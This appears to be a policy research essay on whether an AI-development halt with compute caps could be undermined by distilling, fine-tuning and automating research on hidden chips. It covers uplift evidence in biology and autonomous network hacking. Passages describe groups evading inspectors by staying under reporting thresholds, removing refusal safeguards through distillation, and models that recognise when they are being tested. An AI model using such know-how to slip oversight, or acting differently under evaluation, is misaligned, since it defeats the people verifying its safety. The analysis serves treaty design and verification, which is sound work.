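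The individual lines show the requirement falling 2× a year at one score and 30,000× a year at another, because some lines rest on only a few models released within months of each other. The method also picks whichever model seems to have used the least computation, so a model whose computation has been underestimated is likely to end up on the line. An early version of the analysis gave 200× a year, partly because of a few such underestimates, which Scher then corrected.

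A critic in the comments suspected that the result came from wasteful models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Measuring progress against wasteful models makes it look faster. Scher removed both models and got 44× instead of 60×, while the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. Newer models may do well partly because their developers tuned them for the benchmarks, or because test questions leaked into the training data. Newer models also reason at greater length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. Scher thinks inference usually costs too little to matter to someone who wants a dangerous capability.

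Scher and the critic disagreed less about their predictions than about the method. Scher predicted that matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release would take 20 times less computation, and the critic predicted about 13 times less. Both estimates are well above 3 times, which the critic also considered too low.

Other estimates mostly fall in between. Epoch AI gets about 6× a year from a statistical analysis of ECI scores and training computation. Its literature review gives a best guess of 10× once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. One of the statistical estimates assumed that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell about 3× a year after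 their adjustments, which also suggests a lower rate, though these prices reflect the cost of running models, not training them.

### How long a hidden group might have to wait

Suppose the best model at the halt took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. To match it within the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft, a group needs a 500-fold saving. To match it within 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no report, it needs a 50,000-fold saving. If the requirement falls by a factor $r$ each year, then a saving by a factor $K$ takes

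$$t = \frac{\ln K}{\ln r}$$

years.

| Fall per year | Estimate | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6× | Epoch AI, from ECI scores | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 16× | Scher, median | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60× | Scher, weighted average | 1.5 | 2.6 |

At any of these rates, a group could match the frontier in under six years with a training run that stays within the cap, and in under ten years with a run too small to require reporting. Distilled models could therefore catch up well before the end of a treaty meant to last for decades, unless the rate fell sharply after the halt.

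The table covers only the time until the run becomes small enough. The group also has to carry out the run. If its chips perform $R$ FLOP a year and it waits $w$ years before it starts, it finishes after

$$w + \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{R}\, r^{-w}$$

years. If it starts too early, the run takes very long, and if it waits too long, it wastes time in which it could have been training. The best moment to start is when the run would take $1/\ln r$ years, which is about eleven months at 3× a year and three months at 60×.

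With 16 H100s, the earliest finish is 7.3 years after the halt at 3× a year, 3.2 years at 16× and 2.3 years at 60×. With 1,000 H100s, the figures are 3.5, 1.7 and 1.3 years. A run on 1,000 chips would exceed the cap in all three cases, so the treaty would depend on inspectors finding the cluster. A group with 16 chips could stay under the cap, but it would still be hiding a run that the draft requires it to report.

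These results also depend on how efficient the original model was. The starting figure in the example happens to equal Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. In Epoch's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored slightly higher about a month later with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly an eighth as much. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is an 86-fold reduction in less than seven months, much faster than even the 60× rate. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative and the score differences are within the margin of error, but the comparison shows how quickly others can match an inefficient model with less compute. A group starting from GPT-5's figure would need only a 66-fold reduction to get within the cap, which would take 3.8 years at 3×, 1.5 at 16× and 1.0 at 60×.

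A larger starting figure would lengthen the wait by only months. If the best model had taken 10²⁷ FLOP to train, close to the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, the group would have to wait about eight months longer at 3× a year and two months longer at 60×.

### Which gains would continue after a halt

Researchers measured all of these rates while the frontier was rising, and some of the progress probably depended on that. Scher's lines show how quickly it became cheaper to reach a fixed score. By the time a small model reached the score that GPT-4 had set in 2023, its developers could use much stronger models than GPT-4 to write training data, check answers and help with the code. After a halt, developers could still use stronger models to reproduce older capabilities, but they would have nothing better to learn from when trying to match the frontier. Catch-up would therefore probably slow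 most at the frontier, and a hidden group might match a model from two years before the halt long before it matched the best one. Small students can't always make use of a much stronger teacher, so their slowdown might be modest.

Some of the measured progress also came from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, discussed by Epoch AI, compares modern Transformers with an older network design, the LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation for the same result. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times less, and if the trend continued, the saving would exceed 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. That extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, which stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If it's roughly right, developers gained a lot of efficiency by using the same few inventions at a larger scale. A cap would end that source of progress, and a group limited to 10²²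 FLOP would get less out of those inventions than a large lab does.

Better algorithms and data could still reduce the requirement, though a treaty like MIRI's would restrict research on them and leave much of it to people working in secret. The lowest estimate of progress is Byrnes's 30 percent a year for the core learning algorithm. At that rate, a 500-fold saving would take about 24 years. The estimate excludes improvements in data, so a real group would probably be faster.

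Nobody has measured the rate of catch-up progress under a halted frontier, but the waiting times depend heavily on it. If the halt halved the rate on a logarithmic scale, 16× a year would become 4× and every waiting time in the table would double. At Epoch's best guess, a group would then need 5.4 years to get within the cap and 9.4 years to get below the reporting threshold.

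## How a student model could surpass its teacher during a halt

A hidden group that catches up with the frontier has no reason to stop there. A student model is limited to its teacher's abilities only while it learns from nothing else. The group could also train the student on answers checked for correctness, combine several teachers, discover a better algorithm, or have the models it already holds do the research. Research by existing models is the most serious threat, because a model that could replace human researchers would help with the other three methods too.

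### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning works without a teacher on problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose a group has distilled a student and now gives it a mathematics problem with a known answer. The student writes eight solutions, and the program gives each correct one a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, then computes an "advantage" for each solution:

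$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of the eight are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The calculation doesn't involve the teacher, so the teacher's ability doesn't directly limit the student's.

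DeepScaleR, a model from early 2025, shows what further training can add to a distilled student. Its developers took the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled students, with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Its AIME score rose from 29 to 43 percent. That was slightly above the 40 percent scored by OpenAI's o1-preview, presumably a far larger model, but well below the 80 percent scored by the student's own teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

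R1 had already been through extensive reinforcement learning in mathematics, which may be why such a small student stayed far behind it. A group's student would probably have a better chance of surpassing its teacher on tasks that the teacher's developer had neglected, as long as the group could write an automatic checker for them. Many tasks don't meet that condition. *SARL* (2026) describes the need for objectively correct answers as a bottleneck for this kind of training, which has worked best in mathematics and programming.

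Gains in one subject don't reliably spread to others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A hidden group might therefore surpass frontier models in a few skills that are easy to check long before it had a better model overall.

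### Whether the training adds new abilities

With GRPO, the student learns only from problems it already solves occasionally, because if all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, every advantage is zero.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable without making them capable of anything new. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this.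 When they read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had answered, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

In the experiments, distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve. If the same holds for a hidden group, its student would get new abilities from its teacher, and further training would only refine them.

Even if that is right, the student could still surpass its teacher. A model that solves a problem on 1 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256, so by this measure the problem is already within its abilities. If training raises its success rate to 90 percent per attempt, pass@256 hardly changes. But the student now does better than a teacher that succeeds half the time, and that difference matters to anyone who wants to use the model.

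The later paper *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also disputes the claim itself, arguing that reinforcement learning can build abilities the base model lacked by strengthening the smaller skills that make up those abilities. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and the model gets each step right 70 percent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts, so 256 attempts would probably all fail. The model can still earn rewards on shorter problems that use the same steps. If that training raises its success rate to 95 percent per step, it will solve the twenty-step problem more than a third of the time.

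Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to address the blind spot. They sampled each model 256 times per problem and picked twenty problems that it rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to those twenty, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested this on five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After three rounds, the share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. One of the five models had itself been distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

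A group at the frontier would have no stronger model to write those solutions. But human experts could write them for only twenty problems, so the lack of a better teacher might not stop the group. The experiment doesn't settle whether this would work near the frontier, because Cai and colleagues used small models and compared each one with an earlier version of itself, not with its teacher.

Cheng and colleagues found evidence for both sides. In most cases, especially in mathematics, first-attempt scores rose while pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which Qwen3-14B could rarely solve, training on mathematics raised its first-attempt score from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. They also found that in 12.7 percent of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts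 at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to prove that the base model couldn't have found that strategy.

### How the gains grow with computation

Cheng and colleagues also examined two formulas that researchers use to predict how far reinforcement learning will go. In the log-linear one, a model's score $P$ depends on the computation $C$ spent on this training:

$$P = a + b \ln C$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to the early part of a run. Each tenfold increase in computation then adds the same number of points. If a model trained on a group's chips scores 40 percent after one month and 50 percent after ten, it will need a hundred months, or more than eight years, to reach 60. The log-sigmoid formula predicts even smaller gains near the top, because its curve flattens towards a maximum. Cheng and colleagues derived conditions under which each formula is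 a good approximation. The fitted curves predicted later performance better for some training data and tests than for others, so nobody can use them to say exactly where a hidden group would stall.

Diminishing returns help a treaty, since a small cluster would soon exhaust the gains that take little compute. But those gains are easy to obtain. By a rough count, the runs on Qwen3-14B took less than 10²² FLOP even if every attempt reached its maximum length, so MIRI's draft wouldn't require anyone to report them.

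### Several teachers and longer inference

A student with two teachers can surpass both of them overall. If one existing model is best at chemistry and another at programming, a student trained on the first model's chemistry answers and the second model's programs might get a higher average score than either. It still shouldn't beat the better teacher in either subject, so copying can be expected to reach, at most, the best existing performance in each skill.

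A student can gain more from several teachers if the group training it can check their answers. Suppose three teachers each solve 70 percent of a set of problems and make their mistakes independently. At least one teacher is right on 97 percent of the problems, so a group that can recognise correct answers has a nearly complete set of solutions to train on. Without a way to check, the group could use the answers that at least two teachers agree on. Those answers would be correct for 78 percent of the problems, but the group would have to trust the majority. Real models often make the same mistakes, especially if their developers distilled them from one another, so the actual gain would be smaller.

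More inference can have a similar effect. If a student costs a twentieth as much to run as its teacher, its owner can run it twenty times for the same money. A student that solves a problem on 10 percent of attempts will then solve it 88 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent and a program can pick out the correct one. The results of Yue and colleagues suggest that this helps on real problems, since their base models overtook the trained ones through repeated attempts.

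The teacher's owner can run more attempts too, so this advantage depends on who has more chips to spare. A group could make the gain permanent by training its student on the solutions it found, but that is essentially reinforcement learning again and still depends on checkable answers.

### New algorithms found in secret

A better algorithm could improve a copied model in every subject at once. The question for a treaty is how much computation people need to find one. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated this for 36 innovations in pretraining that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the computation behind every experiment in the original publication. Some of the best-known ones took very little:

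| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 9 minutes |
| AdamW | Decides how far to shift each weight | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 19 minutes |
| Transformer | Network design of current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 42 minutes |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the network stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 hours |
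| FlashAttention | Speeds up the Transformer's central operation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 11 hours |

The times are based on the same optimistic chip speed as before. A cap equal to the training computation of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

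These figures leave out failed experiments, which can use far more computation than the successful ones researchers publish. They also exclude post-training and whatever the leading companies have kept secret. The computation behind a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trend continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Researchers may need less than that, because people with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Barnett expects that under a strict cap they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

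An idea also has to work at large scale, and Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many ideas do well in small experiments but fail in large ones. A hidden group could find promising ideas with a few chips but would have trouble telling which of them would improve a frontier model. Finding out would take a larger cluster, which inspectors could detect more easily.

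Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention of that size wouldn't let a group with a few chips build a model like GPT-6 Astra from scratch. To surpass the original, a group that already had a good copy would instead need a method that gets more out of fine-tuning or inference. MIRI's draft names such methods as a major risk because they could arrive with little warning.

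### Existing models as researchers

Few people have the skills to make these discoveries, which has so far limited what a small group could do. Models that do research could remove that limit. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its staff already give research tasks to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed unaided 46 percent of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March.

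Results varied widely around the average. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference. In the months up to August, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026). Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

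Partial automation has a limited effect on the pace of research. If agents did half of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take half as long. For a tenfold speed-up, agents would have to do 90 percent of the work. The 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it isn't an estimate of the share of OpenAI's research that agents could do.

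METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published three studies on the subject in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. On tasks with checkable answers, time horizons reach up to 27 hours for public models and are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

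METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task, but a hidden group short of chips would want this kind of help.

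The third study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at a whole company and drew on internal evidence that outsiders rarely see. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent the acceleration from continuing. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

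Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* concludes that AI can't yet do so, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. At present, a copied frontier model would make a skilled group faster but wouldn't enable an unskilled one to do the work of a research lab.

If models could do all the research themselves, the premise of the ceiling argument would be false. A halt freezes the best existing models, but a frozen model that can do research can design a better one, which could then do better research. This cycle would continue only if the models improved faster than the remaining discoveries got harder.

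A shortage of chips would still slow a hidden group down. OpenAI expects computation to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks disappear. A group with 16 H100s would have to divide them between running its artificial researchers and testing their ideas, so it would progress much more slowly than OpenAI does. But half of the innovations that Barnett studied would have needed no more than eight chips, and a treaty meant to last for decades would give even a slow group plenty of time.

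The date of the halt therefore matters a great deal. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, delaying the halt by a year would make them about ten times longer. Scher and colleagues want a halt to come before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research.

### Restricting research

The research ban in MIRI's draft also covers work that would make violations harder to detect, such as methods for training one model across many scattered sites. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Scher's reasons are that most people and companies obey the law and that investors would leave.

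The draft's list of approved training methods would stop a group that invented an algorithm on hidden chips from using it on a large monitored cluster, though not on the hidden chips themselves. This matters because the best ideas need large runs to yield their benefits. The list is less useful against the other ways a student could surpass its teacher. If it included today's reinforcement learning algorithms, a developer could use them to improve a distilled student, and only the draft's limit on post-training computation would restrict this.

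Scher's paper lists 28 ways to verify a research ban. For detecting secret projects, it rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the most promising. A treaty could pay people who report violations, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. It could also offer them and their families asylum. Inspectors could interview researchers, as they may interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention also lets countries request inspections of any site at short notice, though none has ever done so.

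Known AI companies are easier to watch. Inspectors could work inside them full time, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's have done at power plants since 1978. Software could scan a company's code for forbidden research and show inspectors only what looks suspicious, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also test a company's models regularly, since an unexplained improvement would suggest a violation. Such a result would justify an investigation but wouldn't be proof, because evaluators can't yet predict how well a model should perform, and some models recognise when they are being tested.

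These methods have a reasonable chance of working while research depends on people. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so intelligence agencies know roughly whom to watch. A secret project has to recruit some of these people, and any of them might reveal it.

### Verification without human researchers

A group that used models as its researchers would need far fewer people, perhaps only a handful to buy chips and keep them running. That would leave inspectors with few recruits to trace and few potential whistleblowers. The group could also run as many copies of its model researchers as its hardware allowed. Scher says that most AI research now takes both experts and computation, but will take only computation once models are good enough.

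Inspectors would then depend on finding the chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since one hidden site could house both the AI systems doing the research and their experiments.

Automation makes one part of verification easier. Constant surveillance of human scientists raises serious legal and moral objections, while fewer people would object to software that reads everything a model writes. But the software could only read the output of models running on chips that inspectors already monitor.

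Scher also suggests keeping models from becoming capable researchers. For example, a treaty might allow no more than 5 percent code in a new model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research. These rules would apply only to models trained after the halt, so if a capable model already existed, the treaty would also have to keep it away from anyone with hidden chips.

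## Whether capabilities that exist at the halt are enough for serious harm

Even if a halt worked as intended and no copy ever surpassed the models that existed when it began, people could still do great harm with the capabilities they already had. A ceiling on capability helps only if the world can tolerate anyone having the capabilities below it. This is the main objection to a treaty that allows distillation to continue.

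The objection gets stronger the longer the treaty lasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people would attempt a biological attack if they had a capable model without safeguards, and that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in any given year. There would be one successful attack a decade on average, and the chance of at least one during a thirty-year treaty would be about 95 percent, even if the models never improved. A risk that seems acceptable for a year may therefore not be acceptable for decades. Wider copying would also increase the number of people who could try.

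How close existing models come to enabling serious harm depends on the type of attack. A language model can do the work of a cyberattack itself, but it can only give advice on the physical laboratory work that a biological attack requires. The evidence of danger is much stronger for cyberattacks.

### Help for novices in the biology lab

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal lab experience spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how a researcher makes a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Half, chosen at random, could consult the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,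 and the rest had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but that difference could be chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using data from all the tasks, they estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

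So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate, but it is evidence against a very large effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. The models of mid-2025 probably provided much less than a fivefold improvement.

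Models look much more useful in tests that people do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't making full use of what the models could do.

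The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. For example, if 20 percent of the internet-only group had succeeded, 54 percent of the AI group would have. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

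Two things may explain why so little of this carried over to the lab. One is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. If that were the only obstacle, better models wouldn't help novices much, and biology would be fairly safe from copies of any model. The other is bad advice from the models, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found was common when they went through the participants' conversations and notebooks.

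The clearest example from Rodriguez and colleagues is a task in which participants had to assemble DNA. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded. Poor hands-on skill may explain only some of the failures, because the notebooks show that many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method, so the success rate at the practical step may have been as high as 41 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the other 27 might have failed even with the right materials and method. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect.

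AISI has some evidence in the same direction. In its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. However, the heavier users may have been more determined to begin with.

Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices because they already have the practical skills and are more likely to notice when a model is wrong. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test on protocols related to virology and catastrophic biological scenarios, in which biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. None of the plans was fully viable. There are far fewer such biologists than novices, but each would need much less help.

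Developers have been more cautious about their models than the lab trial alone would justify. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both decisions were precautions and don't show that either model would have been enough for an attack.

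The lab evidence is therefore reassuring mainly about models that are now a year and a half old, while a halt at the end of 2026 would leave much more capable models in existence.

### Attacks on computer networks

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. It has about 20 computers, and an attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack.

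AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no route that its designers deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computation.

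The simulation had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a real company with good defenders would be harder to attack. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Ordinary customers would use GPT-6.2 Astra with those safeguards on, but a hidden group with its own copy would run it without them.

Open-weight models are some way behind, though how far depends on the test. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored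 32.2 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better on the ranges. Moonshot released it in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the counts for a range called Doing Life and lists real-time antivirus software and patched machines among the new ranges' defences.

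| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 stalled partway, about level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete it |
| ExploitBench | Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent | Leading US models averaged 76.2 percent |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 runs | Claude Mythos 5 finished 2 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro never finished | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs |

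A score of 3 against 2, with ten runs each, doesn't show that either model is better. But anyone can now download a model that hacks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. A treaty signed today couldn't take that ability back, though it could still limit access to the much greater ability of the models that solved Zero Energy.

Cost is unlikely to deter an attacker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long run on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was less capable, but an attacker could afford to run it against many targets.

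Attackers have already used AI in real operations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it described a spying campaign by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the work in attacking about thirty organisations, and broke into a few. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, which slowed the attackers. Anthropic could detect the campaign and close the accounts because the model ran on servers it could monitor, but it could not have monitored a copy on the attackers' own chips.

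### The weaknesses in cryptography

The best models at a halt may be ones the public has never used. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had independently found flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on, while testing their own unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed as long as the methods have. The companies did not say which methods are affected or how they found the flaws, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected.

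The announcement suggests that unreleased models are ahead of public ones, but doesn't prove it, because the companies did not say that a released model would have missed the same flaws. Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, presumably because they think those models might help.

The danger of a treaty's ceiling therefore depends partly on how secure unreleased models are. A group that stole one could look for further weaknesses without telling anyone, an ability it might never get from copying only public models, even perfectly.

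### What a copy keeps

If a hidden group distils a model into a smaller one, the smaller model will probably keep some dangerous abilities better than others. Small distilled models tend to retain narrow reasoning skills better than obscure facts. Much of hacking relies on such skills, and a program can automatically check whether an attack on a test network worked, so the group could use reinforcement learning to improve the smaller model's hacking after distillation.

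A full attack also requires the model to follow a plan for many hours, which may be harder to copy. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the closed frontier on short, specialised tasks but almost seven months behind on the ranges. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also couldn't tell whether models got stuck on the ranges because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long attack.

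Biology depends more than hacking does on broad and exact knowledge. The errors in the lab trial's advice were often about details, and a small student that had lost many facts would probably make more of them. Its owner could give it scientific papers to search, but couldn't easily check its advice without doing the experiments. Relative to its teacher, a small student is therefore likely to be better at hacking than at advising on biology. This weakness offers no protection against someone who downloads or steals a large model instead of distilling it.

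A distilled model can also miss skills that its teacher never displayed. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on software exploits compared with American models. This would make sense if Moonshot trained it partly on the outputs of models that refuse such requests. If that was the cause, the effect may not have lasted long. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on the new ranges three months later, although the ranges measure something different from ExploitBench.

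A group that can download an open model might still distil it because the original is too large for its chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", which presumably means about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 38 H100s. At half a byte, they would need 19, which is still more than the 16 that MIRI's draft allows outside declared facilities. A group with fewer chips could run the model slowly by keeping part of it in ordinary memory, or distil it into a smaller model and lose some ability.

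#### Why safeguards don't carry over

The developer of a closed model can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running separate programs that check its inputs and outputs, and banning customers. Only the refusal training is part of the model itself. A model distilled from it may not learn to refuse, because the people who distil it choose the training examples and can leave out every refusal.

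Open-weight models have much the same problem. According to AISI, users can cheaply remove trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and developers can't fix weaknesses in copies already downloaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks even without such changes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as a few months behind the best closed models in capability and far behind them in safety.

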